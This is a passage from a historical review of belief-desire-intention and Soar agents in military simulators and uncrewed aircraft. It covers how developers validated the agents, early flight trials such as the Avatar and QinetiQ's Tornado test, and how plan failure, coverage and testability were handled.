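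Interview answers also reflect the missiles, sensors and enemies of the year they were given, and the agent will keep using them after they are out of date. The source field in a TDF tactic lets an analyst who learns that a manual has changed look up the tactics that came from it. Knowledge from conversations is harder to trace, unless the programmers recorded who told them what.

Some defence researchers have used experts' knowledge to help human planners instead. *Developing Army Decision Support Tools from Problem-Solving Meta-Strategies of Tactical Experts* (Thiele and Temby, 2019) describes Bright Fox, a project of the Australian defence laboratory, the army and the company Rheinmetall that aims to build software to help commanders understand the situation during tactical planning. A strategy such as "work out what the enemy most wants to protect" is useful advice to a captain but too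 general to serve as a step in a BDI plan.

### How developers checked the behaviour

Nielsen and colleagues list three ways the TacAir-Soar developers checked their pilot agents. They linked the rules to the doctrine, documents and interviews behind them, so that a reader could trace a behaviour to its source. They let people inspect an agent's decisions while it flew, and they had experts evaluate the result. After the 1998 exercises, the experts wanted to know more about what the agent took into account, so the developers built a display that showed its picture of the situation alongside its decisions.

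The display was an important improvement, since an agent can do the right thing for a bad reason. If it turns away from a missile because it mistook the missile for a friendly aircraft on a collision course, a spectator will approve of the turn. The links are also useful, but they show only that a rule has a source. A programmer may have misread the interview or left out the condition that made the advice sensible.

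Grant's *Assessing Intelligent Software Agents for Training Maritime Patrol Aircraft Crews* reports a more careful expert assessment, done in Canada in the late 1990s. It tested Soar agents that played two crew members of an Aurora, a submarine-hunting aircraft. One interpreted the sound from buoys dropped in the sea, and the other, the tactical navigator, directed the hunt. The officer who normally assessed human navigators rated the missions on the standard qualification form, without knowing whether a person or an agent had been the navigator.

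All-agent crews passed in one of the two scenarios and failed in the other. Crews with a human navigator and an agent listening to the buoys passed every time. The recordings also showed a fault in the agent navigator. In one scenario, the submarine changed course from roughly north to east, and the agent planned a pattern of five buoys to the north. It then regained contact and detected the new course, but still completed the northern pattern. Human navigators usually dropped only part of a pattern at a time and abandoned it as soon as better information arrived.

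This is the overcommitted agent of the Tileworld experiments in a realistic setting, and an interview could easily produce it. A navigator asked how to find a submarine after losing contact with it will probably describe laying a pattern of buoys ahead of its last known course. The interviewer also has to ask what the navigator would do after dropping three buoys and then learning that the course was wrong.

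Grant also checked the crews' conversations and found a difference that the qualification form alone would not have shown. Only the all-human crews cross-checked one another's work or discussed how to divide tasks, because the agents had no model of what their crewmates were doing. Grant therefore judged the agents competent enough for practising individual skills but unsuitable for training a crew to work together.

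The evaluation covered two scenarios, and the agents had no rules for the attack itself. No expert could watch every run in a study of thousands of simulated battles. Suppose an agent makes an obvious mistake in 6 per cent of runs. An expert who watches 50 runs chosen at random has about a one in twenty chance of never seeing the mistake (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), but in a study of 10,000 runs the agent would make it in about 600.

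Even this calculation overstates the reliability of the expert's verdict, because it assumes that the demonstrated runs are a fair sample of the runs in the study. Demonstrations tend to feature the situations that the developers had in mind when they wrote the plans. If the analyst then gives the enemy a new missile, the agent meets situations that were in no demonstration, so the expert's approval does not cover them. Cases can also go unchecked if the expert who approves the behaviour also described it in the interviews, since that person may forget the same case twice.

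Comparing models with recorded human behaviour would give stronger evidence, but the data have been scarce. A book from the US National Academies on modelling human behaviour for military simulation concluded that researchers still had to define and measure situation awareness before they could build valid models of how people actually achieve it. Until they had more data, it recommended modelling how people ought to assess a situation. An expert can judge such a model fairly well in the cases they are shown.

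Developers can at least choose those cases better by having an expert try to beat the agent, using any means the simulator allows. Human pilots who were free to fly as they liked had already surprised TacAir-Soar's developers in 1994, and an expert trying to win will look for such surprises deliberately.

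## From the simulator to uncrewed vehicles, 2002–2010

Agent Oriented Software, the Melbourne firm that sold JACK, hoped that pilots could check plans on the ground and also give them to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside their own. In *The automated wingman*, Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues (2002) proposed that the pilot direct the aircraft by specifying tactics and leave the rest to software.

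The pilot would make a plan by combining building blocks, which were tactical behaviours and events the aircraft's sensors could detect. In an invented example, "patrol 20 miles ahead of me, and if a radar locks on to you, turn away and report" joins three behaviours with one event. Wallis and colleagues thought pilots could readily understand BDI plans, but writing them still took an experienced BDI programmer working with an expert. They wanted to remove the programmer from that process, and presented the building blocks as a first step.

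An order like this leaves out most of what a wingman needs to know, such as when to return for fuel. Wallis and colleagues expected the wingman to rely on "common-sense" behaviour when carrying out orders. A programmer would have to write that behaviour beforehand, and so would still decide much of what the aircraft did.

The background plans could also conflict with the pilot's order. Suppose the pilot tells the wingman to follow a vehicle until it stops, and the fuel runs down to the reserve before then. If the background plan always takes priority, the pilot can never choose to sacrifice the aircraft for the information. Gunetti (2011), in *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs*, lists expendability among the main advantages of uncrewed aircraft, so this would be a significant restriction. If the order always takes priority, a busy pilot who forgets about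 the fuel loses the aircraft by accident.

*An Agent-oriented Ground Vehicle's Automation using Jason Framework* (Barros, Heringer and colleagues, 2014) reviews several attempts to use agents to control vehicles. According to the paper, the wingman existed only in simulation.

### An agent above an autopilot

A real aircraft needs constant small corrections to stay level and on course. A BDI agent is badly suited to making these corrections because its plans consist of separate steps and its interpreter takes time to choose a plan. Developers therefore left the flying to an autopilot and had the agent direct it, much as DSTO's simulated pilots had left the manoeuvres to the Fortran model PACAUS.

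In Gunetti's design, which used Soar agents in a simulated aircraft, the autopilot held the pitch, altitude, heading and speed, kept the wings level and handled navigation. With a BDI agent, the two layers might work together like this:

1. The autopilot flies towards the current waypoint, a point on the map, and reports the aircraft's position and speed.
2. Connecting software turns these numbers into beliefs, such as "waypoint 3 reached".
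3. The agent matches the new beliefs against its plans.
4. If a plan calls for a change of route, the agent sends the autopilot a different waypoint.
5. The autopilot keeps flying throughout, whether or not the agent has finished choosing.

The last step is the main safety benefit of the arrangement, because if the agent stalls, the aircraft keeps flying its old route instead of crashing. It also means the agent contributes less than it may seem to. Gunetti writes that uncrewed aircraft could typically already fly a route that people had planned beforehand. The difficult part was changing the route in flight, since the information behind any plan is usually incomplete and may be wrong. A BDI agent can make some of these changes if one of its plans suits the new situation.

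### The Avatar over Graytown

In 2004 an agent written in JACK changed the route of a real aircraft, the Codarra Avatar, an uncrewed aeroplane weighing 5 kg. The agent ran on a Hewlett Packard iPAQ, a handheld computer linked to the flight control system. The aircraft flew a 2 km course over the Australian Army's Graytown range, north of Melbourne. DSTO organised the project.

Flight International reports that the aircraft had two optional waypoints, about 500 metres east and west of its original track. The agent used GPS readings of the wind and data on the aircraft's performance to work out which route was quicker, and directed the autopilot to that waypoint. GPS measures the aircraft's movement over the ground, and comparing this with its movement through the air gives the wind.

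Suppose, for illustration, that the Avatar has an airspeed of 15 metres a second, that a steady wind of 5 metres a second blows from the west, and that two waypoints lie one kilometre ahead, one 500 metres to the east and the other 500 metres to the west. The aircraft would reach the eastern waypoint in about 68 seconds and the western one in about 93, so choosing the eastern one would save about 25 seconds.

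The saving depends on where the aircraft goes next. If it continues to a point two kilometres straight ahead of its start, it must come back across the wind. Each route then consists of the same two legs in the opposite order, and both take 160 seconds. An agent that compared only the times to the first waypoint would wrongly conclude that one route was faster. The choice matters only if the waypoint is a destination in itself, the wind differs between the two sides, or the layout is less symmetrical than in this example.

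On the Graytown flight, the agent had to compare two estimated times and pick the shorter, which a few lines of ordinary code could have done. People had placed both waypoints in advance, and, as Barros and colleagues point out, a person flew the Avatar by hand until it reached a safe height. Nichols reports that Agent Oriented Software described the flight as the world's first truly autonomous one under an intelligent agent. Andrew Lucas, the firm's managing director, said aircraft with the software were "essentially thinking for themselves". The firm also said that agents could deal with lost radio contact, poor visibility at landing or enemy radar by consulting contingency plans stored on board, but the accounts of the flight describe only the choice of route.

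The flight established that a BDI agent could run on a cheap handheld computer and redirect a real aircraft using the wind direction it had just measured. In a simulation, the wind would have come from the same computer as everything else.

*Experiences with the design and implementation of an agent-based autonomous UAV controller* (Karim and Heinze, 2005) compared two designs, both written in an agent language, for adding autonomous control to an existing uncrewed aircraft. Karim and Heinze began by objecting to the word "unmanned", arguing that most such aircraft were "uninhabited" or "remotely piloted".

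One of their designs used the standard arrangement, with a layer above the flight control system to manage the mission. The other was an autonomous controller that followed a model of human decision-making often cited in writing on military command. Their description fits the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) proposed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Orienting means working out what the observations mean before choosing a response. DSTO's simulated fighter pilots divided up their reasoning in much the same way.

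Karim and Heinze's preliminary findings were that the human model was feasible and useful. One likely benefit is that the model separates measuring from choosing. If plans respond directly to wind readings, a programmer who later wants to account for rain has to revise each of them. If other plans first combine wind and rain into the belief "the eastern route is slow", the plans for choosing a route can stay as they are. However, the comparison came from a single project, which used Codarra's aircraft. Barros and colleagues regard the system's dependence on one type of aircraft as a limitation.

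Agent Oriented Software planned to fly two communicating aircraft within a year, and Lucas looked forward to one operator controlling ten. He contrasted this with the American Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft that needed more than 25 people on the ground.

### One pilot directing four aircraft

In the 1990s, Jeremy Baxter tried to reduce the number of operators that battlefield simulations needed. He later worked on uncrewed aircraft at QinetiQ, a British defence research company. *Controlling Teams of Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (Baxter and Horn, 2008) describes a partnership between a human operator and a set of agents. The operator sets the tasks, and the agents organise themselves to carry them out. With a "variable autonomy" interface, people can keep more or fewer of the decisions. Baxter and Horn evaluated the system in several trials with human operators in a detailed simulation.

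QinetiQ then tested it in flight. SpaceWar's *QinetiQ World First Flight Demo Of Multiple UAV System* (2006) describes the first flight, for which the company converted a BAC 1-11, a twin-engined airliner, to stand in for an uncrewed aircraft. An operator directed the airliner and a group of simulated aircraft in a mock attack on a moving ground target. In 2007 an RAF test pilot in a Tornado fighter took charge of the airliner and three simulated aircraft partway through his flight.

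The pilot gave only general orders. The Engineer's *Flight plan* quotes the technical leader, David Walker, describing an order to check an area and report anything of interest. If the aircraft found a possible target, the pilot could order a picture of it. He then ranked the targets and authorised the attack, and the agents divided the work among themselves. The pilot always made the final decision to fire.

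The test pilot, Andy Blythe, judged that managing the group was no more demanding than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod, according to Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*. His judgment is useful evidence about workload, but it comes from one test pilot, who was probably more skilled than a tired squadron pilot under fire. Issuing such orders is also much easier than composing plans from building blocks, which the automated wingman would have required.

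QinetiQ saved money by putting the three simulated aircraft in the back of the airliner, as boxes of hardware running the same autonomy software. The airliner and the three simulated aircraft appeared on the Tornado's screens as four separate aircraft, and the pilot did not know which was real. This was a fair test of how a pilot handles four aircraft, but it made teamwork easier than it would be in real operations, because the four sets of agents sat a few metres apart and presumably did not have to communicate by radio. The helicopter teams of the 1990s had broken down partly because messages got lost, and a team in separate aircraft would face that problem constantly. QinetiQ kept the Tornado and the other aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of each other because at greater distances the data link might fail and leave an aircraft isolated.

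The agents' computer also sent the autopilot lower-level commands than in the Avatar. FlightGlobal reports that a computer the size of a large shoe box fed roll, pitch and speed commands straight into the airliner's autopilot. An autopilot can manage for a while if its next waypoint is late, but not if its next roll command is, so the software between the agents and the autopilot had to meet timing requirements that the Avatar's agent did not.

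It is uncertain whether QinetiQ's agents were BDI agents. Agent Oriented Software was supplying JACK to the company by 2004, and Baxter and Horn cite the theory of joint intentions that shaped the American helicopter teams. But the news reports only call the software "agent-based". This history includes QinetiQ's flight trial mainly because it was the decade's largest with cooperating agents.

### A German design for finding air defences

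Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008), in *OpCog*, looked at the problem from the point of view of the German industrial company ESG. Their uncrewed aircraft had to find surface-to-air missile batteries and similar targets on a mission to suppress enemy air defences. Each aircraft carried either a radar, which could locate a target exactly, or an electro-optical sensor, which could identify its type. The mission succeeded only when the team had located and classified every target, so the aircraft had to cooperate.

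The aircraft worked in two phases. In the coarse phase, the team divided the area into sectors, and each aircraft searched its own. In the fine phase, the aircraft formed subteams with at least one sensor of each kind, divided up the targets and planned routes that limited the threat to themselves.

Before building their agents, Reichel and colleagues compared Soar, BDI and two models of human cognition, ACT-R and COGNET. They judged Soar and ACT-R unsuitable because of their complicated syntax, inflexible design, missing tools and weak support for teams. They found the BDI theory straightforward, but thought mission planners would find the formal languages for writing beliefs, goals and plans difficult to understand. Wallis and colleagues had claimed nearly the opposite. Reichel and colleagues therefore specified the agents in BDI terms and built them with iGEN, a toolkit for COGNET in which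 developers define knowledge and goals graphically.

The goals formed a tree with two added time relations. BEFORE means the agent must achieve one goal once before it pursues another. ALWAYS means it must achieve the first goal and maintain it.

| Relation | Example | If the first goal lapses |
|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | Build the team BEFORE maintaining it | No effect, since once was enough |
| ALWAYS | Maintain the team ALWAYS while searching the area | The search stops until the team is whole again |

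If the enemy destroys one aircraft, the goal of maintaining the team is no longer met, and the survivors must rebuild the team before they resume searching. The software rechecked these relations at every update, so it could catch changes that the simple BDI interpreter described earlier would miss. But a single loss can halt the search for every aircraft, possibly while they are still within range of the missiles.

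The definition of success causes another difficulty. If all the aircraft with electro-optical sensors are lost, the team can no longer classify anything, so the mission cannot succeed and, under the requirements, the aircraft must end it. Yet the remaining radars could still give exact positions, which a commander might want very much.

Reichel and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with an operator of uncrewed aircraft watching. The agents generally carried out the mission as required, but larger scenarios were hard to evaluate because the combined behaviour of the aircraft became so complex. Like Wallis and colleagues, the company still needed specialist programmers with a background in agent technology, which it regarded as a drawback.

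### What the simulator had supplied

In a simulation, an agent can receive the belief "contact is hostile" directly from the simulator. Some simulators add errors on purpose, as PACAUS did for its radars, but a programmer still chooses the kinds of error. A real sensor supplies only a stream of slightly wrong numbers, and somebody has to decide when those numbers are enough to form a belief.

Suppose the true side wind in the Avatar example is only half a metre a second and the typical measurement error is one metre a second. If the errors are normally distributed, the agent picks the slower waypoint about three times in ten. One such mistake delays the aircraft by only about two seconds. The greater danger is that the agent takes a fresh reading every few seconds and reverses its choice each time the measured wind changes direction, so that the aircraft swerves from side to side. The remedy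 is the commitment that the Tileworld experiments favoured in fast-changing worlds, such as a rule that the agent switches only if the other route is at least ten seconds faster. Without measurement noise, the programmer might never have noticed that the plan needed such a rule.

Noise can also delay an agent's decisions. A belief that flickers between true and false posts an event at every change, and with enough events a PRS agent could take a second to notice each one, as in the earlier example. In that second the Avatar would travel about 15 metres, and a jet at 200 metres a second would travel 200, so the agent might not decide until the aircraft had passed the turning point.

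It is also harder to tell whether an action has succeeded outside a simulator. A step in a BDI plan either succeeds or fails, but a gust may carry an aircraft 40 metres to one side of its waypoint. If the software requires a closer pass, it counts the waypoint as missed, and the aircraft may circle back. If the tolerance is too generous, the aircraft may photograph the wrong field. Radio messages create similar uncertainty. When a pilot sends an order and hears nothing, the aircraft may have missed the order, or it may have obeyed and failed to get its reply through. Reichel and colleagues allowed for part of this by requiring the aircraft to share each result with the team and the operator at once, so that losing an aircraft would not also mean losing its data.

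Barros and colleagues had to define what counted as arrival for a radio-controlled car. They used Jason, a BDI language, on a Pentium 4 computer, but do not state whether the car carried the computer. The car had to drive ten metres to a GPS position and stop within a metre of it. It succeeded on a course with no obstacles.

The printed program contains a fault. One plan drives the car forward and applies whenever the car is running. A later plan stops the car and applies when it is running and has arrived. On arrival both plans apply, and Jason normally picks the one written first, so the car would keep driving. The real car stopped, so the program used in the test was probably different from the printed one. Adding "and has not arrived" to the first plan's context condition would fix the fault.

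Certification was an obstacle that did not arise in simulation. Reichel and colleagues attribute the absence of highly autonomous uncrewed aircraft from service to the complexity of the functions and to the safety, reliability and predictability that such aircraft require. Gunetti adds that European and North American countries usually confined uncrewed aircraft to separate airspace, and that suitable legislation did not yet exist. The trials limited the problem because the Avatar flew over an army range, with a person controlling it near the ground, and QinetiQ's only real aircraft in the uncrewed role was an airliner.

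The flexibility of a plan library makes certification harder. Even the small library of 31 plans described earlier allows 59,049 different sequences. A simulator running one a minute would take about 41 days to cover them all. Test flights at one an hour would take nearly seven years without a break, and repeating them in different winds would take longer still. From about 2010, some researchers therefore turned to mathematical proof that an agent would never make certain choices.

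### What became of the systems

None of the agents from this decade clearly led to an aircraft in regular service. In their 2014 review of the field, Barros and colleagues cite the Avatar as earlier research. They also describe UAVAS, a 2011 system that used Jason to control a small four-rotor helicopter and added 16 commands to the language for the purpose.

QinetiQ's technology passed into two larger British programmes, as The Engineer reported at the time of the Tornado trial. Taranis was a £124 million project to develop an uncrewed combat aircraft, and ASTRAEA was a £32 million study of how uncrewed aircraft might fly in civil applications. Gunetti's thesis, which grew out of ASTRAEA, used three Soar agents in simulation only: one to plan the flight, one to judge whether the plan needed changing and one to carry it out.

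QinetiQ continued to test the idea of a crewed aircraft directing uncrewed ones. Janes (2020) reports a trial with a helicopter and a small drone, and Jennings (2024) reports one in which a crewed BAe 146 gave tasks in flight to a Banshee, a jet-powered target drone. QinetiQ claimed that the later trial was the first British teaming of this kind between jets, and this time the uncrewed aircraft was real. Both trials continue the 2007 concept, though not necessarily with the same software.

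In Germany, Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) describes software called Mindshare that supplies the teaming logic for uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with the air force's Eurofighters. The division of labour is close to the one Wallis and colleagues proposed in 2002. Other developers have moved the boundary between the agent and the autopilot. In July 2026 the American defence research agency DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was controlling the flight of a modified F-16 under human supervision, a task the Avatar's agent left to the autopilot.

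## What happens when a plan fails, 2002–2020

A gust, a faulty missile launcher or a lost radio message can make a plan fail even if it was sound when the agent chose it. Most BDI languages handle such failures in roughly the same way. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) illustrates this with an agent that wants to go home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus at any time. Suppose it walks to the station and finds that the trains are late.

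1. The step "check that the train is on time" fails. The whole train plan fails with it, and the agent skips the remaining steps.
2. The agent rules out that plan for the rest of this attempt to get home.
3. It tests the context conditions of the other plans again, because things may have changed since it set off. It is raining, so the agent chooses the bus.
4. If the bus drivers are on strike, the bus plan fails too. If the rain has stopped by then, the agent cycles.
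5. If no untried plan applies, the goal fails. If that goal was a step in a larger plan, the larger plan also fails, and the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal above it.

Step 4 has a flaw. The agent still owns a bicycle, but it has walked to a station and then to a bus stop, presumably leaving the bicycle behind. The author of the condition "has a bicycle" assumed that the agent had not yet left. Recovery often starts a plan in a situation its author did not anticipate.

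The agent also can't undo its actions. A planning program that reaches a dead end can go back and try another branch because it hasn't carried out any of the steps. Sardina and Padgham point out in *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning* that a BDI agent generally can't do this because it has already acted in the real world. For example, a fighter that switches plans after a missed shot has one fewer missile.

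### The goal-plan tree

Researchers often draw a plan library as a *goal-plan tree*. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and only one of them has to work. Below each plan are its subgoals, and the agent has to achieve all of them. This invented tree is for a fighter escorting strike aircraft, and includes the three interception plans from the earlier illustration:

```
protect the strike aircraft                (goal)
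    A. fight off the threat                (plan)
         intercept contact                 (goal)
             1. long-range shot            (plan)
             2. close to identify          (plan)
                  contact identified       (goal)
                      fly closer           (plan)
             3. withdraw and call support  (plan)
         rejoin the strike aircraft        (goal)
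    B. turn the strike aircraft back       (plan)
```

Suppose the contact is hostile, and the fighter is not outnumbered and has two missiles, a radar lock and plenty of fuel. The agent chooses Plan 1, but the missile sticks on its rail and the plan fails. Plan 2 doesn't apply because the contact is hostile, and Plan 3 doesn't apply because the fighter still has a missile and is not outnumbered. "Intercept contact" therefore fails, and Plan A fails with it. The agent returns to the top goal, chooses Plan B and sends the strike aircraft home, even though the fighter still has a working missile.

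A pilot would fire the second missile, but the agent doesn't because it has already tried Plan 1. The rule against repeating a plan prevents an agent from choosing the same failing plan forever. The programmer can keep the rule and still let the agent fire the second missile by not specifying in the plan which missile to use. The interpreter then treats "fire the left missile" and "fire the right missile" as two instances of Plan 1, and an agent that fails with one may try the other.

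### Giving a goal its own tests

In the procedure above, a goal succeeds when one of its plans runs to the end. That is a poor test for a missile attack, since an agent can launch and guide a missile perfectly and still miss. In 2002 Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, proposed a language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), in which the programmer writes a goal as

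Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

This means "achieve condition *s* using the plans *P*, and fail if condition *f* becomes true". Their example is a hungry cat that wants to reach some food on a table. It jumps onto a chair, but someone moves the chair away from the table, so the cat takes a new route via a shelf. It finds food on the shelf and abandons the rest of the route. If someone had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its original plan and still been hungry.

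A CAN agent checks a goal's success condition *s* and failure condition *f* before each step. If either is true, the goal has succeeded or failed, and the agent aborts any plan still running for it. If a plan ends with neither true, the agent tries again. For "intercept contact", *s* would be that the contact is destroyed, friendly or being handled by another pilot, and *f* might be that it has landed or entered airspace the fighter must not enter. A CAN agent would also have used its second missile, because it starts again with the full set of plans when all of them have failed.

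The programmer therefore has to specify when a goal counts as impossible. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent drops a goal when it no longer believes the goal possible, whereas a CAN agent drops it when *f* is true, and *f* covers only the kinds of impossibility the programmer anticipated. The TacAir-Soar aircraft that flew out of the battle area on a forgotten controller's order would have needed an *f* such as "no word from the controller for ten minutes".

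CAN agents could also be too persistent. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has run out of soda but sells bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, may stop trying to quench its thirst, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda. An aircraft that behaved like the CAN agent would circle an empty refuelling point until it ran out of fuel, even if it could have reached another airfield.

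Sardina and Padgham's revised language, CANPLAN2, lets the agent drop a blocked subgoal when another plan for the goal above it can run. The agent looks for alternatives at the lowest level first, which preserves as much of its earlier work as possible. If it finds none at any level, it keeps the subgoal and waits. Sardina and Padgham proved that a CANPLAN2 agent never keeps a goal once it believes that *s* or *f* is true.

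Waiting is reasonable in a shop, but an aircraft burns fuel while it waits. Sardina and Padgham also acknowledge that an agent may overcommit if a plan can always start but never works. For example, a fighter that can always fire from extreme range might fire all its missiles and miss, because the rules assume that a plan has a good chance of succeeding whenever its context condition is true.

### Cleaning up after an abort

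A CAN agent can abort a plan between any two steps. Suppose a controller reports that the contact is friendly while the fighter is guiding a missile towards it. Under the definition above, "intercept contact" has now succeeded, so the agent drops the goal and stops Plan 1 while the missile is still flying towards the friendly aircraft.

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) has no place for the steps that should follow after a plan fails. The programmer has to write them separately and in the right order: warn the other pilot, command the missile to destroy itself if it can receive the command, then release the radar lock and tell any wingman who is waiting for the result. When the agent aborts several nested plans, it should normally clean up the innermost one first, so that it deals with the missile before it rejoins the formation.

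BDI languages provide different places for clean-up steps. In Jason, a failed goal posts an event, and the programmer writes plans to respond to it. Clean-up can go in these plans, but the programmer must also specify the recovery. A short standard pattern restores the usual method of trying the other plans. 2APL, another agent language, has rules that replace a failed plan with a different one. Bordini and Hübner precisely defined Jason's failure handling and the commands an agent uses to drop its own goals and intentions, which earlier formal accounts had omitted. But clean-up that runs only after a failure would not help the friendly pilot, because the interception counted as a success.

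### Measuring the gaps in a library

An agent can recover only if it has another plan that applies. *Measuring plan coverage and overlap for agent reasoning* (Thangarajah, Sardina and Padgham, 2012) proposed measures of how well a plan library provides for this. *Coverage* is the percentage of possible situations in which at least one plan for a goal applies. *Overlap* measures how far the plans apply in the same situations, and its simplest version is the percentage of situations in which more than one applies.

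The three interception plans depend on five yes-or-no facts: whether the contact is hostile or still unidentified, and whether the agent has a missile, has a radar lock, has fuel above reserve, and is outnumbered. A friendly contact ends the goal, so it needs no plan. The five facts give 2⁵, or 32, situations.

At least one plan applies in 28 of them, so coverage is 87.5 per cent. More than one applies in eight, so overlap is 25 per cent. In the remaining 20 covered situations exactly one plan applies, and if it fails the agent has no alternative until something changes, as with the stuck missile. No plan applies in these four:

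| Contact | Missile | Radar lock | Fuel above reserve | Outnumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hostile | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unidentified | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unidentified | Yes | No | No | No |

In all four uncovered situations, the fighter has a missile and is not outnumbered, which is how many interceptions begin. This is true of eight of the 32 situations, and the library covers only half of those eight. Overall coverage is much higher because "withdraw and call support" applies in all 24 situations where the agent is outnumbered or out of missiles. A simple count treats every situation as equally likely, so an analyst should also ask which gaps a pilot would meet most often.

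If Plan 3 also applied when fuel was low, it would close three of the gaps and raise coverage to 31 out of 32. The remaining gap, a hostile contact with no radar lock, needs a new plan for regaining the lock.

An agent can also use coverage to choose between tasks. *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection*, by Waters, Padgham and Sardina, examines an approach in which the agent works first on the intention with the lowest coverage, because a change in the world is most likely to make that one impossible. A patrol aircraft that has to photograph a ship and relay a message would take the photograph first if the photograph needs daylight and clear weather and the message can be sent at any time.

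The measure has a serious limit, because it is based only on the facts that the plans mention. Whether a friendly aircraft is in the missile's path, for example, is a sixth fact that no plan mentions. Adding it gives 64 situations, of which the library still covers 56, or 87.5 per cent. In four of those 56, Plan 1 lets the agent fire past a friendly aircraft. If the programmer corrects this by adding "and the path is clear" to Plan 1, two more situations have no applicable plan, so coverage falls to 84 per cent even though the library is safer.

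A high coverage score is also easy to obtain. The agent going home has 100 per cent coverage because its bus plan applies at any time, including during a bus strike. Coverage is therefore most useful for finding situations that the author meant to handle but missed, and it cannot reveal a fact that nobody thought of.

### How many ways can it go?

Recovery also makes an agent much harder to test. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the runs that a library allows, where a run is a sequence of actions and whether each succeeds or fails. Their smallest example is a goal with two plans, each with one action, *a* or *b*.

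| | Runs that achieve the goal | Runs that fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recovery | *a* works; *b* works | *a* fails; *b* fails | 4 |
| With recovery | *a* works; *b* works; *a* fails, then *b* works; *b* fails, then *a* works | *a* fails, then *b* fails; *b* fails, then *a* fails | 6 |

The difference grows quickly in larger trees. Suppose a goal has *j* plans, each of which can work in *w* ways and fail in *x* ways. The agent picks one of the *j* plans to try first. Either it works, or it fails and the agent has to succeed with the *j* − 1 plans that remain. The number of successful runs is therefore

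*S*(*j*) = *j* × (*w* + *x* × *S*(*j* − 1)), with *S*(0) = 0,

and the number of failed runs is *j*! × *x*ʲ, because every plan has to fail and the agent can try them in any order.

In the next example, each of the two plans has an action, then a subgoal, then another action, and each subgoal is a copy of the small goal above. Such a plan can succeed in four ways because the subgoal can. It can fail in seven ways. The first action can fail (one way), the subgoal can fail (two ways), or the last action can fail after the subgoal succeeds (four ways). The formulas give 64 successful runs and 98 failed ones, a total of 162, compared with 14 without recovery. A third plan of the same kind would raise the total to 3,414.

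Winikoff and Cranefield programmed both examples in JACK, forced it through every possible choice, and got the same counts as their formulas, six and 162 runs. The formulas therefore describe a BDI system that people actually use, at least for small trees.

A tree with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions has 128 successful runs if the agent does not recover from failed plans. With recovery, it has about 6.3 trillion successful runs and about 18 trillion failed ones. A computer that tested a million runs a second would need more than nine months to test them all. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths, and usually far fewer. For a tree of 91 goals, the number of runs has more than a hundred digits.

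The earlier example of a plan with ten subgoals and three plans for each allowed 59,049 sequences. If each of the 30 smaller plans is a single action that can fail, then by the same arithmetic recovery raises the number of successful runs to 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion. Testing them all at one a minute would take about a million years instead of 41 days.

To exclude runs with implausibly many failures, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only runs of the 91-goal tree in which no more than a tenth of the actions failed, and about 10⁴⁸ remained. Because real plan libraries may be less regular than their trees, they also analysed a workflow system with 57 goals that the car maker Daimler had built with BDI agents. It had 294,912 successful runs without recovery and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with recovery, depending on how many actions each plan contained. That is fewer than a regular tree of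 similar size might have, but still far too many to test. Daimler's developers had found it hard to write context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten of their test scenarios.

Recovery is worth this trouble because it makes the top goal less likely to fail. The table shows how likely the top goal of the 91-goal tree is to fail when each action has a 5 per cent chance of failing.

| | Chance that the top goal fails |
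|---|---|
| No recovery | 72% |
| Recovery, and an untried plan always applies | 0.81% |
| Recovery, with a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies | 12.8% |

Once the agent could recover from failed actions, small gaps in coverage therefore did far more harm than unreliable actions. The calculation assumes that actions fail independently, which overstates how well recovery works in combat. Enemy jamming may defeat every plan that needs radar at once, in which case three such plans are little better than one.

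Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, softened the earlier conclusion about testing. If tests only have to exercise every branch of the program, 141 are enough for the 21-goal tree and 6,391 for the 91-goal tree, and both numbers are feasible. But software engineers generally regard this as the minimum standard, and it is a weak one for agents because a plan may work when tried first and fail after another plan has changed the situation. For example, the tests might try cycling home only from the place where the agent keeps its bicycle, and not after another plan has taken the agent elsewhere.

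Failed runs are especially hard to test. They outnumber successful runs, but each is unlikely, so random trials seldom reach them. Winikoff and Cranefield compared BDI agents with human pilots and surgeons, who also cannot be tested in every situation and for whom organisations provide safeguards such as a co-pilot. They also suggested reducing the number of runs by keeping trees small or switching recovery off, but noted that this would remove the flexibility that made the agents attractive.

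### Planning past the library

If the library has no suitable plan, the agent could in principle create one. Researchers have added two kinds of planning to BDI languages.

With *lookahead planning*, the agent still uses only the plans in its library, but checks before acting whether its choices will work together. Suppose a fighter aircraft has to escape from an enemy and then reach its base. It can escape by a fast, low dash, which burns a lot of fuel, or by a longer route at high altitude. Both plans apply, so an ordinary BDI agent may choose the dash and discover afterwards that it lacks the fuel to get home. An agent that looks ahead works through both choices, using a description of each action's requirements and effects, and rejects the dash.

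*Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages* (Sardina, de Silva and Padgham, 2006) gave such planning a formal basis, and CANPLAN2 includes it. The programmer marks the parts of a plan that the agent must work out in advance. If the agent finds no complete solution for a part, that part fails before the agent has taken any irreversible step in it. The planner does not consider recovery, so it finds only solutions in which every step works. An agent might therefore reject a course of action that it could have completed with one change of plan.

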